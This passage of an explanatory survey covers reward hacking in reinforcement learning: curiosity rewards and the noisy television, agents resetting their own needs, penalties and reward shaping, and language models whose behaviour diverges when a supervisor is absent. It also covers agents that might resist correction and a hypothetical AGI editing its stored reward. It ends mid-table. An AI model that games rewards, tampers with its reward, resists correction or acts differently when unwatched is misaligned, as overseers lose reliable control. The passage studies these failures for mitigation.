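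What an agent learns depends on the algorithm as well as the feedback. Uesato and colleagues' Q-learning method adjusts for how often the agent asks about each action. Without that adjustment, the same feedback can produce a policy that tampers. Everitt and colleagues report evidence that some common algorithms naturally produce agents that anticipate changes to themselves, while others, such as Q-learning, may produce agents that ignore them. Designers could therefore unintentionally build an agent that resists correction.

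Removing an incentive from training does not guarantee a safe policy. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model could still pursue a reward hack because of a "character" it acquired in some other way.

Training language models on the observed reward can make a mismatch worse. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted older safety gridworlds into text. In one, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always counts it as a violation. Before any training on the task, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 in observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden score. When the researchers trained smaller models on observed reward, the gap between the two scores widened. The models could already earn some reward at the start, so they settled on working strategies before they found safer ones. The same process could also reinforce tampering,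 although taking the shortcut is not itself tampering.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, try to give this kind of learner some of the planner's protection. When their agent has a new experience, such as earning an unexpected reward, it trains two copies of itself for a while, one with the experience and one without. It then scores the two policies using its current estimates of reward and future value, and keeps the experience only if including it doesn't lower the score.

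They tested this on a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch makes each rock appear worth +10 instead of −1. An ordinary learner exploited the switch. The new agent rejected experiences that led to pushing rocks, and it ended up performing about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The method also worked in three other gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks.

Checking the policy after a single training update did not work reliably, because by the time the policy changed, the agent's estimates already favoured the hack. Training the copies for longer shows how an experience would change the policy before it alters the original estimates. A simpler method, which froze the reward estimates after initial training, did as well as using the true reward in five of the seven tasks but failed where those estimates contained errors.

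The agent also needs some early experience without reward hacking, so that it has sound estimates to judge with. In one gridworld, 300 training steps in a safe version were enough, but without any, the agent did no better than an ordinary learner. Opryshko and colleagues warn that poor early estimates can entrench bad preferences. An agent that first learned to value rocks, as in Everitt and colleagues' gridworld, might therefore reject the experiences that would teach it to gather diamonds.

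## Rewarding learning itself: curiosity and the noisy television

An agent has to find a diamond before it can learn that diamonds bring reward. If that takes 20 correct moves in a row, with five possible moves each time, an agent that moves at random will manage it about once in 95 trillion attempts. Designers therefore often add an intrinsic reward for something the agent can achieve straight away, such as meeting a surprise, reaching a new place or learning how something works:

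total reward = outside reward + β × intrinsic reward

The weight β sets how much curiosity counts compared with the task. Designers hope that what the agent learns will be useful later. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, gives the example of a baby that is neither hungry nor thirsty but still moves its eyes, fingers and tongue to see what happens. Once it can predict the effects of its actions, it can plan how to get what it needs.

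Designers might instead leave the agent to work out when exploring is worthwhile. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, accepts that an ideal planner would do this, but argues that a real agent has limited computing time and would waste a huge amount of it rediscovering curiosity from scratch. He assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks, and explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

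### Surprise and novelty

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) sorts intrinsic rewards into three families. Curiosity rewards depend on the agent's predictions, entropy rewards depend on how rarely it has visited a place, and competency rewards depend on whether its actions reliably lead to outcomes it can tell apart.

The simplest curiosity reward is for prediction error. A network f predicts what the agent will observe after taking action a in situation x, and the reward is the squared distance between the prediction and the real observation:

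intrinsic reward = |f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)|²

Here φ turns an image into a shorter list of features, so the network doesn't have to predict every pixel. As the agent gets to know a room, its predictions improve, the reward falls toward zero, and the agent moves on.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents never received the game score or a signal that a game had ended. Agents using features learned from their own actions still outscored a randomly moving agent in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the remaining bricks form more and more complicated patterns, while losing restores the familiar wall, so a curious agent tries to stay alive. In some games, though, the curious agents did worse than random play.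 Burda and colleagues suspect that curiosity works well partly because people design games to lead players from one interesting thing to the next.

A program can also reward novelty without making predictions. It counts how many times, n, the agent has been in a state and gives a reward of 1/n or 1/√n. With the second formula, the reward is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. A robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so researchers often use "pseudo-counts", which estimate how familiar an image is by using similar images the robot has already seen.

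Such bonuses don't always help. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) compared a novelty bonus with the task reward alone on three small puzzles with doors and keys, and found no clear difference. The comparison used only five runs per method, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

### An agent with a remote control

A prediction can fail because the agent has something to learn, or because nobody could have predicted the outcome. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin and assigns heads a probability of 0.5, which is the best anyone can do. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the squared error is 0.5² = 0.25 on every toss. Every hundred tosses therefore earn 25 units of surprise reward, even though the agent has nothing to learn from them.

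Burda and colleagues built a version of this problem by putting a television in a simulated 3D maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel, so it could produce something unpredictable at any time. They compared this with the same kind of maze without a television. Metoyer (2026) reports in *Satisfied, Not Solving* that the television drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned to reach the outside reward. Burda and colleagues conclude that an agent that is itself the source of randomness "can reward itself without making any actual progress".

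The television is a case of reward farming, like the static that can trap a knowledge-seeking agent. It also resembles the rat's lever, because the agent has a button that produces reward without helping with the task. Metoyer points out that a reward for prediction error has no cap, so the button never stops producing reward.

In the same year, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, tried to remove chance from the prediction problem. Their method uses a target network f with random settings that never change, and a second network f̂ that learns to copy its output:

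intrinsic reward = |f̂(x) − f(x)|²

The target's output is meaningless but always the same for a given image. The predictor matches it well for images like those it has trained on and badly for unfamiliar ones, so the error measures novelty. Flipping a coin stops producing reward once the predictor has learned the target's outputs for pictures of heads and tails, because the predictor doesn't have to predict which side will come up. A television that never runs out of new pictures is a harder problem, since each picture may be unfamiliar.

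Burda and colleagues tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Agents that received only the intrinsic reward consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. The best agent that also received the game's rewards often found 22.

They also noticed a way that an agent could farm rewards. To encourage risky exploration, they let the agent's expected curiosity reward continue past the end of a game. If they had done the same with the game's own points, an agent could have collected an early reward, died on purpose and started again to collect the same reward.

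### Schmidhuber's learning progress

The television would not have surprised Schmidhuber, whose 1990 agents earned reward for prediction error. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, observes that such an agent will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable, although its model of the world can't improve there. The paper proposes rewarding the improvement instead:

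learning progress = expected error before learning − expected error after learning

The coin contrasts with a switch that always turns on a light. If the agent starts out 50% sure that the light will come on, and each press halves its remaining doubt, its confidence rises to 75% and then 87.5%. Its squared errors are 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0156 and so on.

| What the agent does 100 times | Total reward for error | Total reward for progress |
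|---|---:|---:|
| Tosses a fair coin | 25 | 0 |
| Presses the light switch | 0.33 | 0.25 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error prefers the coin, while one rewarded for progress prefers the switch until it has learned what the switch does. Schmidhuber tested rewarding progress in a world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others followed rules. The agent rewarded for progress reduced its errors on the predictable reactions up to ten times faster than an agent exploring at random, because it soon found the states where it could still improve.

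The 2008 paper restates progress in terms of data compression. An agent stores everything it has done and observed, and looks for shorter ways to encode it. Newton's law of gravity, for instance, is a short formula that greatly reduces the number of bits needed to record many falling apples. The agent's reward is the number of bits it saves by improving its compressor:

intrinsic reward = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

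C can be the length of the compressor's shortest description of the history plus the length of the compressor itself. An agent in a dark room soon has nothing left to compress, and an agent watching white noise never finds anything it can compress, so Schmidhuber classes both as boring. The agent is interested in regularities that it doesn't yet know but can learn. In an example from the 2010 paper, red boxes contain new patterns that are easy to learn and blue boxes contain noise. The agent learns to open the next red box, although it has never seen what is inside.

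Both compressors have to encode the same history, and the amount they encode matters. Suppose the coin-tossing agent shifts its prediction from 50% to 60% heads after seeing a head. Its error on that toss falls from 0.25 to 0.16, which looks like progress. But over a history of 50 heads and 50 tails, the total error rises from 25 to 26. A program that checked only the latest toss would reward the agent for fitting noise. Checking the whole history would prevent this, but it takes longer as the history grows. Schmidhuber says that practical systems up to 2010 had looked at only parts of it.

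### Newer ways to ignore the noise

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) still describes the noisy television as an open problem. Its method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses one network to predict the next observation and another to predict how large an error the first network would have made before its latest round of training. The reward is the predicted old error minus the actual new one, both on a logarithmic scale. For television static, the second network learns to predict large errors, so the reward averages about zero.

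In one test, an agent explored a simulation of a car on a hill, where the task gave rewards at only three randomly chosen points. The noisy version added a control, much like the television's remote, that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. Hou and colleagues divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and measured how many the agent reached.

| What the intrinsic reward is based on | Regions reached without noise | Regions reached with noise |
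|---|---:|---:|
| Prediction error, using features the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Learning progress lost the least to noise, but without noise, three other methods in the study, including those in the first and third rows, explored close to or more than 90% of the regions. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is small compared with the variation among its five runs. In a 3D maze with 2,176 places, learning progress reached the most places in two noisy versions (1,434 and 1,340), but another method did best without noise (1,276).

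Hou and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, their reward is zero only when the agent has gained no information, and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of the information gained. An agent that learns a lot therefore can't earn almost nothing, but the proof doesn't rule out an agent faking achievement by learning little and earning a lot.

Prediction error can also fail to reflect learning. A network's error may stay level, or even rise for a time, while its internal settings change in ways that help later. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) notes that a reward based on change in error would then indicate that the network had stopped learning or was unlearning. It proposes measuring how the settings are changing instead. This may detect progress that a test would miss, but a change in settings is less directly tied to anything an outsider could check.

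*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) replaces the fixed output of random network distillation with samples from a normal distribution, to make the novelty bonus more consistent. Its analysis assumes that different states have independent distributions, which may not hold for states that look alike. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) ask how an agent could predict which data will let it make progress. They treat interestingness as a rule of thumb for this prediction and study mathematically when it can work.

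### Forgetting, relearning and home-made puzzles

An agent rewarded for learning progress can gain extra reward by forgetting what it has learned and relearning it, just as the robot could gain new bits by forgetting what was in its drawers. Subtracting reward for forgetting prevents this. With discounting, the cycle then leaves the agent with slightly less reward than if it had not forgotten anything, because the loss comes before the gain.

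Schmidhuber's 1991 paper describes two rewards. The main one adds up positive and negative changes, which gives some protection against forgetting on purpose. The alternative rewards the absolute size of the expected change in the predictor's output, so it doesn't distinguish learning from forgetting.

Even counting losses works only if the program detects them. Neural networks can lose old knowledge as they learn something new. Suppose an agent's network learns to predict room A, then loses that knowledge while learning to predict room B. If the program measures progress only in the room the agent is in, it records the gain in B but not the loss in A. The agent can then return to A and earn the same reward again, and could keep walking back and forth forever without editing its memory. This is an argument from the formulas, not an experimental result.

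An agent could also make puzzles for itself. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) describes a thought experiment by Steve Rayhawk that uses a pseudorandom generator, a short program that expands a small number, called a seed, into a long string of random-looking bits. The agent uses an n-bit seed it hasn't read to produce 2ⁿ bits, then reads the seed. With n = 20, the agent's history first grows by 1,048,576 bits that it can't compress. Once it knows the seed, it can replace them with 20 bits and a short program. It earns about a million units of reward for a discovery that would interest almost nobody, and it can repeat the process with a new seed. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a similar objection after a talk by Schmidhuber in 2009, in which the agent builds a device that encrypts simple data and then reveals the key.

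The trick works because the formula rewards the agent for compressing the million bits but doesn't penalize it for creating them. A designer could reduce the reward for every bit added to the history. But then opening a red box would also bring a penalty, and the best plan might be to sit in the dark room.

Looks shows that the size of the false reward depends on how C treats computing time. If C ignores it, the agent can already describe the string by a program that tries every seed until one fits, so reading the seed saves nothing. If C adds one bit for each doubling of running time, as one of Schmidhuber's measures does, reading the seed saves only about log₂ n bits, or 4.3 bits when n is 20. Both results assume that the agent can use such a search program, but the real agents that compression progress is meant for often lack the computing resources to do so.

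Looks proposes giving each kind of data a weight, with zero for pseudorandom strings and a positive weight for books or human faces. This would block the trick, but the designers would have to decide beforehand what is worth learning, which a curiosity reward was supposed to leave to the agent.

In another of Schmidhuber's designs, from 1997, two modules bet against each other on the results of experiments. The loser's reward passes to the winner, so the pair can't increase their total reward by setting puzzles. One module might still gain by betting on something only it knows, but the other can decline the bet.

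Neither Rayhawk's puzzle nor Yudkowsky's device is an experiment, whereas Burda and colleagues trained real agents on the television.

### When the best-paid experience teaches less

Even an agent that fakes nothing may learn less than it could. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, work out what agents would do if they maximised common curiosity rewards perfectly. Their main example is a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. Inspection mode tells it whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns off a display. Play mode keeps the display on, and the display responds to the agent's button presses with partly random digits and colours, following a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in either mode.

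Inspection is more informative than playing. An agent that inspects knows the rule, so it can generate typical display outputs itself, and it hears the same alarm as an agent that plays. An agent that plays can never fully make up for skipping inspection, because however long it has waited in silence, the alarm might still ring later. For any waiting time, some possible delay would make its answer about whether the alarm will ever ring no more reliable than a coin toss.

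Several rewards nevertheless favour play:

- A novelty count pays more for the display's varied outputs than for a blank screen. With a bonus of 1/√n, seeing one picture 100 times earns about 18.6, while seeing four pictures 25 times each earns about 34.6. In the alarm example, every agent that maximises the count bonus over 64 or more steps skips inspection.
- A reward for surprising observations pays for the display's randomness, as it did for the coin. The best policy skips inspection however far ahead the agent looks, as long as it discounts the future at all.
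- Empowerment, a competency reward, measures how much the agent's actions can influence what it observes later. The working display gives it one bit of influence and the blank one gives it none.

Information gain, the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in, does better. Over any finite period, it favours inspection. It fails only if the agent sums its gain over an infinite future without discounting. Both modes then total two bits, because the agent that plays becomes more certain on average as the silence continues. Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain always favours a strictly more informative policy if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some probability. The ideal knowledge-seeking agent therefore had roughly the right goal, at least in its later, noise-proof form.

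How a designer measures a change of belief also affects what the agent prefers to learn. In another example, an agent can learn four hidden bits all at once, or learn three of them one at a time without ever learning the fourth. One possible reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 possible worlds. Learning all four bits at once moves one world's probability from 1/16 to 1 and the other 15 from 1/16 to 0, for a total change of 1.875. Learning a single bit doubles the probability of half the remaining worlds and reduces the rest to 0, for a total change of 1. Learning three bits one at a time therefore earns 3, so the agent prefers it to learning all four at once. Rewarding information gain instead gives 4 for the first option and 3 for the second.

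The result for compression progress is less complete. Viteri and colleagues give a two-button example in which one of the highest-reward policies explores poorly, but the example assumes that the designers fix the compressor's language before choosing the set of possible worlds. Viteri and colleagues leave open what happens if the compressor is given that set.

These results concern perfect maximisers, and Viteri and colleagues trained no agents. A real learner might inspect the machine by accident, or gather useful evidence during training that its final policy would not seek. The researchers also construct a score that rises whenever exploration strictly improves, but prove that no algorithm can calculate such a score accurately in every case. In a small planning study, a simplified version left less uncertainty about longer interactions than an established belief-based reward in 18 of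 22 sets of possible worlds, with two ties and two losses.

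## An agent that can declare its own needs met

Designers can reward an agent for satisfying needs, as eating satisfies hunger. A need can't fall below zero, so this reward is limited. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer tested whether that limit prevents reward hacking by giving agents an action that set all their needs to zero. The best policy used the action once or twice and then did the task, but almost none of the agents learned to do the task.

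### Reward for a falling need

Rewards of this kind are called homeostatic, after homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and so on within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define an animal's "drive" as its distance from the ideal state. An event's reward is how much it lowers the drive, so food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one. They prove that an animal that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted deviations from the ideal state.

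The proof holds only if the animal correctly estimates how much an event will lower its drive. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that, because digestion is slow, animals estimate the benefit of food and water from taste and smell. This could explain why animals like saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no calories. It could also explain why thirsty animals in one experiment learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not a key that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach.

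Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, argues that bounded goals are safer because they lower the stakes and give an agent less reason to take extreme actions. In Pihlakas's gridworlds, an agent loses points for having too little food or too much, and extra food doesn't make up for a lack of water. Pihlakas concludes that specification gaming, another name for reward hacking, "should not be possible" there. But those agents have to eat and drink to meet their needs and can't simply declare them met.

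### The reset action

Metoyer used two small gridworld tasks. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent earns a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit) if it succeeds and nothing if it fails.

The agent also has needs to explore, to grasp and to open. Each need starts an episode at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and grows a little at every step. Seeing a view for the first time in an episode lowers the need to explore by 0.1. Picking up the key reduces the need to grasp to zero, and unlocking the door does the same for the need to open.

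drive = explore² + grasp² + open²

intrinsic reward = drive before the step − drive after the step

The drive starts at 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.75. If we ignore growth, the agent gets a reward of 0.5² − 0.4² = 0.09 for the first new view and 0.25 for picking up the key. It needs the key and the open door to finish the task, so these rewards lead it in the right direction.

In some runs, the agent could also use a reset action that set all three needs to zero. An agent that uses it at the start of an episode receives the full reward of 0.75 at once. This is reward-input tampering, since the needs fall without the agent exploring, grasping or opening anything.

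### Why solving the task pays more

An agent can't accumulate reward by repeatedly resetting its needs, because they have to grow back first, and it loses reward while they grow. At a growth rate of 1/160 per step, three needs take 80 steps to rise from 0 to 0.5. The agent loses 0.75 reward over those steps, and the next reset restores only that amount.

The same cancellation limits the reward for a whole episode. Let D₀ be the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and D₃ the drive after each of three steps. Without discounting, the total is

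(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − D₃

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because everything between the first and last terms cancels. With a discount factor γ, it becomes

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − (1 − γ)D₁ − γ(1 − γ)D₂ − γ²D₃

The drive is never negative, so the terms after D₀ can only reduce the total, regardless of the number of steps. This remains true after a reset, because zero is an ordinary value for the drive. However the agent behaves, it can't earn more than 0.75 in an episode from its needs.

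An agent that never solves the task therefore earns at most 0.75 in total. In DoorKey, an agent could instead reset its needs once and then take a typical shortest path of 17 steps to the goal. With γ = 0.99 and slow growth, it would get 0.75 for the reset, lose at most about 0.03 as its needs grow back, and get about 0.82 for reaching the goal. Its total would be roughly 1.54, about twice the limit for an agent that only resets.

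After the experiments, Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task. On every layout, at the growth rates used with the reset, a solution with one or two resets earned at least 1.46. Metoyer also calculated the best policy exactly on a smaller grid, which removed the need to explore. That policy used the reset once at a growth rate of 1/160 and twice at 1/40, and reached the goal both times. It earned only 0.012 more at the first rate and 0.048 more at the second than the best policy without the reset.

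In Metoyer's gridworlds, an agent that gives up the task loses reward, even by its own tampered count, whereas an ideal reward-seeking agent uses Ring and Orseau's delusion box because faking gives it the most reward.

### What the agents learned

Metoyer trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. Some runs used normalisation, which rescales the differences between actual and expected results within each batch of experience. Each run lasted two million steps and counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end.

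| Task | Growth per step | Normalisation | Runs solved without the reset | Runs solved with it |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey, agents with the reset solved 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Both groups saw only a 7 × 7 area, so their limited view can't explain the difference, even though Metoyer's check of the layouts assumed full knowledge of each one.

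Agents with the reset also did worse than agents with no needs. With normalisation, agents that received only the task reward solved 11 of 20 runs in DoorKey and all 20 in KeyCorridor. At the slower growth rate, the needs therefore helped agents learn DoorKey if the agents could not reset them, but did more harm than good if they could. Without normalisation, agents that received only the task reward never learned DoorKey, so that comparison is uninformative.

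Olds's rats pressed the lever over and over, but Metoyer's agents used the reset on only 6% or 10% of steps at the slower growth rate, depending on normalisation, and on 27% or 19% at the faster rate. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would use it on 14% of steps. Their policies were close to random overall. They picked up the key in 73 to 92% of DoorKey episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17%, and most episodes ran almost to the time limit. Their needs stayed low throughout, and they collected 93 to 96% of the maximum reward available from those needs. Metoyer therefore thinks it safer to say that PPO failed to learn the task than that it learned to tamper.

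### Why the learning failed

Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts almost at random will use the reset often enough to keep its needs low, so it already gets nearly all the reward its needs can provide. It has little left to learn from them except when to use the reset. Reaching the goal would bring much more reward, but this happens rarely, and the many small rewards for resets may obscure it in a normalised batch.

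The reward formula also suggests that resetting the needs removes most of the reward that guides the agent. If the needs grow at the slower rate and the agent resets them every ten steps, its need to grasp never exceeds about 0.06. Picking up the key then earns a reward of at most 0.004 instead of 0.25. This would explain why the needs stop helping, but not why agents did worse with them than with the task reward alone.

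The training records fit the idea that the agents never learned the task. In DoorKey, 79 of the 80 runs with the reset reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps, and 77 of those later failed. Metoyer had predicted that at least a fifth of such runs would have partly learned the task before getting worse, but only 7 had.

That was one of nine failed hypotheses out of 23. Metoyer also expected growing needs to speed up learning, but these agents learned no faster than agents whose needs never grew. The benefit seems to have come from the one-time rewards for the key and the door. Even without the reset, some agents farmed reward by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. Metoyer thought they might start doing this before they had found the goal, and so started some of them in the goal room. This made no real difference, with 10 of 20 farming the key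 compared with 9 of 20 before.

All the runs used PPO with nearly the same settings. Metoyer did not vary the entropy bonus, which encourages an agent to keep its choices random, even though the failed policies were nearly random. A bug also made the program miss door openings in the first episode of each of the 16 parallel copies of the environment. It affected runs with and without the reset, but nobody knows how much it changed the results.

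Çağatan and Zhao found that tuning the entropy setting while training language models in text gridworlds did not stop the models from settling on reward hacks. One of their tests, which involved no training, is closer to Metoyer's result. In Boat Race, an agent gets reward for crossing arrow tiles as it goes round a track. GPT-5-mini sometimes stepped back and forth over one tile, even after writing in its reasoning that it was doing so. It averaged 9.43 in observed reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, averaged 24.07. Stepping back and forth was a bad strategy even by observed reward, although neither model had been told what the task was.

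### What a limit on reward can do

Metoyer's results do not support unlimited rewards. In another DoorKey experiment, without the reset or normalisation, agents received a fixed bonus every time they picked up an object or used a door. All 20 repeated these actions to collect it, with about 297 pick-ups and a total intrinsic reward of 77 per episode. None of the agents with bounded needs did this under the same training settings.

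With normalisation, some agents with bounded needs farmed the key in DoorKey, even though the limit had removed the incentive to do so. At a growth rate of 1/30, 18 of 20 agents farmed it. This was a poor choice because their needs to explore and open kept growing while they satisfied the need to grasp. At 1/20, the farming agents averaged a total discounted reward of −0.94, when they could have earned at least 0.97 by solving the task.

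*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that lowering the maximum reward substantially reduced reward hacking in language models trained on human feedback. These models earn reward from a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. The shape of the limit also mattered, because a reward that grew slowly at first and then levelled off abruptly led to hacking later in training. A ceiling probably helps most when a hack depends on unusually high scores, but Metoyer's agents could collect nearly all the reward for their needs without going over the limit.

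Designers can get a stronger guarantee from potential-based reward shaping, which also uses a telescoping sum. They give every state a potential Φ, such as how close it is to the goal, and add this to the task reward:

extra reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated cyclist that earned reward for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in circles. If the reward were instead the change in a potential, a score for each state that rises near the goal, the cyclist would lose reward for moving away and gain nothing by circling. Over a whole episode, these changes cancel except for the first and last potentials. The agent can't change the first, and designers can set the last to zero, so the extra reward leaves the best policies unchanged.

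Forbes and colleagues extend this method to curiosity rewards that depend on an agent's history. In tests that included a version of DoorKey, it prevented agents from settling on a worse policy. But their guarantee against hacking applies to an agent that has "converged to an optimal policy", which Metoyer's agents never did. A designer must also prove that an agent can find the best policy, which is much harder.

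### Charging for each reset

Metoyer next subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it used the reset. These runs used DoorKey with normalisation and the slower growth rate.

| Price per reset | Runs solved | Share of steps spent on resets | Typical episode length in steps |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 |
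| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 |

On the small grid, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty for each use exceeds about 0.011. Metoyer predicted that PPO would keep using it at a penalty of 0.1 and solve only 3 of 20 runs, but PPO solved all 20. A reset earns more reward the longer the needs have been growing. If nothing else lowers the needs, a second reset brings an immediate net gain about 10 steps after the first at a penalty of 0.01, but only after about 30 steps at 0.1. Frequent resets therefore bring an immediate net loss at the higher penalty, which is easy for a learner to detect.

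Metoyer tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the penalty needed could be anywhere in that range. Agents also still learned more slowly with a penalty of 0.1. Averaged over all of training, they succeeded in 60% of episodes at that penalty, compared with 82% at a penalty of 1 and 90% without the reset.

Osei (2026) reports a similar success in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, with a cleaning robot that could hide dirt from its sensor. The robot was trained on the sensor's score with a different algorithm, a deep Q-network, and earned almost the maximum reward without ever achieving the real goal. When Osei penalised the actions it used to cheat, the final policy stopped cheating and cleaned much better.

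Both designers knew exactly which actions to penalise. In Metoyer's gridworld, the reset was a single action with no legitimate use, so even a very large penalty did no harm. It would be harder to penalise a household robot for covering its camera if it sometimes had to cover it to protect the lens. The agent in REALab that moved its reward blocks a little at a time to avoid a detector would also have avoided any penalty that relied on that detector.

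Designers might not know how large a penalty to set for reward hacking. *IR³* (2026) proposes adjusting the penalty automatically when training language models. The method estimates how much of a model's reward comes from hacking, raises the penalty when that amount passes a limit, and lowers it once the hacking is under control. Designers then don't have to guess the right penalty, but it will be poorly set if the method misjudges what counts as hacking.

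### Needs found by automated search

Metoyer designed the needs in *Satisfied, Not Solving* by hand, so a better set might have resisted the reset. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer used a program to search for a better set. Each candidate had four needs, which an agent could satisfy by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or opening or closing a door or box. The program varied how much each need counted, how far an event lowered it and how fast it grew back. It tried 240 candidates on DoorKey and another task, and scored each by how well agents learned the tasks.

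With the reward chosen for the main tests, agents solved DoorKey in all 20 runs without the reset, but in only 4 of 20 with a free reset. The reset lowered their average success rate over training from 83% to 14%, below the 29% that other agents achieved with the task reward alone. The searched reward was also bounded, at about 0.64 per episode, and agents with the reset collected almost all of it while mostly failing the task.

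Metoyer predicted this collapse in a protocol posted publicly before the search began. For the first study, the only evidence of when the predictions were fixed is Metoyer's own statement. The second study makes the failure harder to blame on one badly designed reward, but it used the same learning algorithm as the first and tested the reset only in DoorKey.

The search could not select for resistance to the reset, because the reset wasn't available while it ran. Metoyer advises designers to include the exploits they expect in the environments they use to choose a reward. That might involve a trade-off. A reset would bring no immediate gain at the start if negative weights on some needs cancelled the positive ones, but candidates with positive weights for picking things up and using doors tended to teach the tasks better. Nobody has yet run the search with the reset available, and even then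 it would select only against exploits the designers had thought to include.

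## Rewarding thoughts in brain-like AGI, and whether a learner would want to fake them

Metoyer's agents could reset their needs from the first day of training, and most never learned to do anything useful. People also have built-in drives and know that some drugs would trigger them directly, yet most never take those drugs. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains the difference with a model of how brains learn what to want. He also uses it to predict the behaviour of "brain-like AGI", an artificial general intelligence that would invent technologies and run complex projects using learning methods similar to the brain's. Nobody has built one, so his predictions rest on neuroscience and on reasoning about the algorithm.

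### How a thought gets its value

In Byrnes's model, a learned world model holds concepts such as "cake" and "money" and combines them into thoughts, which include plans, memories and perceptions. Learned assessors predict what each thought will lead to, such as a sweet taste, pain or reward. A built-in reward system uses these predictions to keep or drop the thought. Evolution or a programmer supplies this system, and learning does not change it. If the thought "I'll go to the shop and buy cake" scores well, the person goes to the shop.

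The assessors start out with random settings and have to learn from experience. As a first approximation, whatever thought is active when a reward arrives gets the credit for it. Someone who tries a new kind of cake would learn to want it like this:

1. The thought "I am eating this cake" is active.
2. Sugar reaches the tongue, and the built-in system produces a reward.
3. The assessors had predicted less reward than this, so there is a prediction error.
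4. Learning raises the value of the concepts in the active thought.
5. The next time the person thinks of the cake, the thought is appealing in itself, and so are plans that include it.

The brain can assign credit or blame to the wrong thought. Suppose a stranger punches someone who is thinking about last night's television. The brain has to turn its attention to the pain before it assigns blame, or the person will flinch whenever they remember the programme. Nausea works over a longer delay and puts people off whatever they tasted a few hours earlier, apparently because neurons that represent tastes stay marked for hours after they fire.

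The assessors change only when a prediction turns out wrong. *AGI and Wireheading*, a forum thread about the same kind of model, gives the example of an AGI that gets reward for earning money. The program stores the reward as a number at a memory address. "I get reward when I earn money" and "I get reward when the number at that address is high" both fit all of the AGI's experience so far, but only the second gives it a reason to edit the number.

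The table below follows such an AGI, using invented numbers and a simple learning rule. The predicted reward is the sum of the active concepts' values. After each event, each active concept's value changes by half the prediction error.

| Event | Active concepts | Predicted reward | Actual reward | Value of "earn money" afterwards | Value of "raise the number" afterwards |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
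| First sale | Earn money | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
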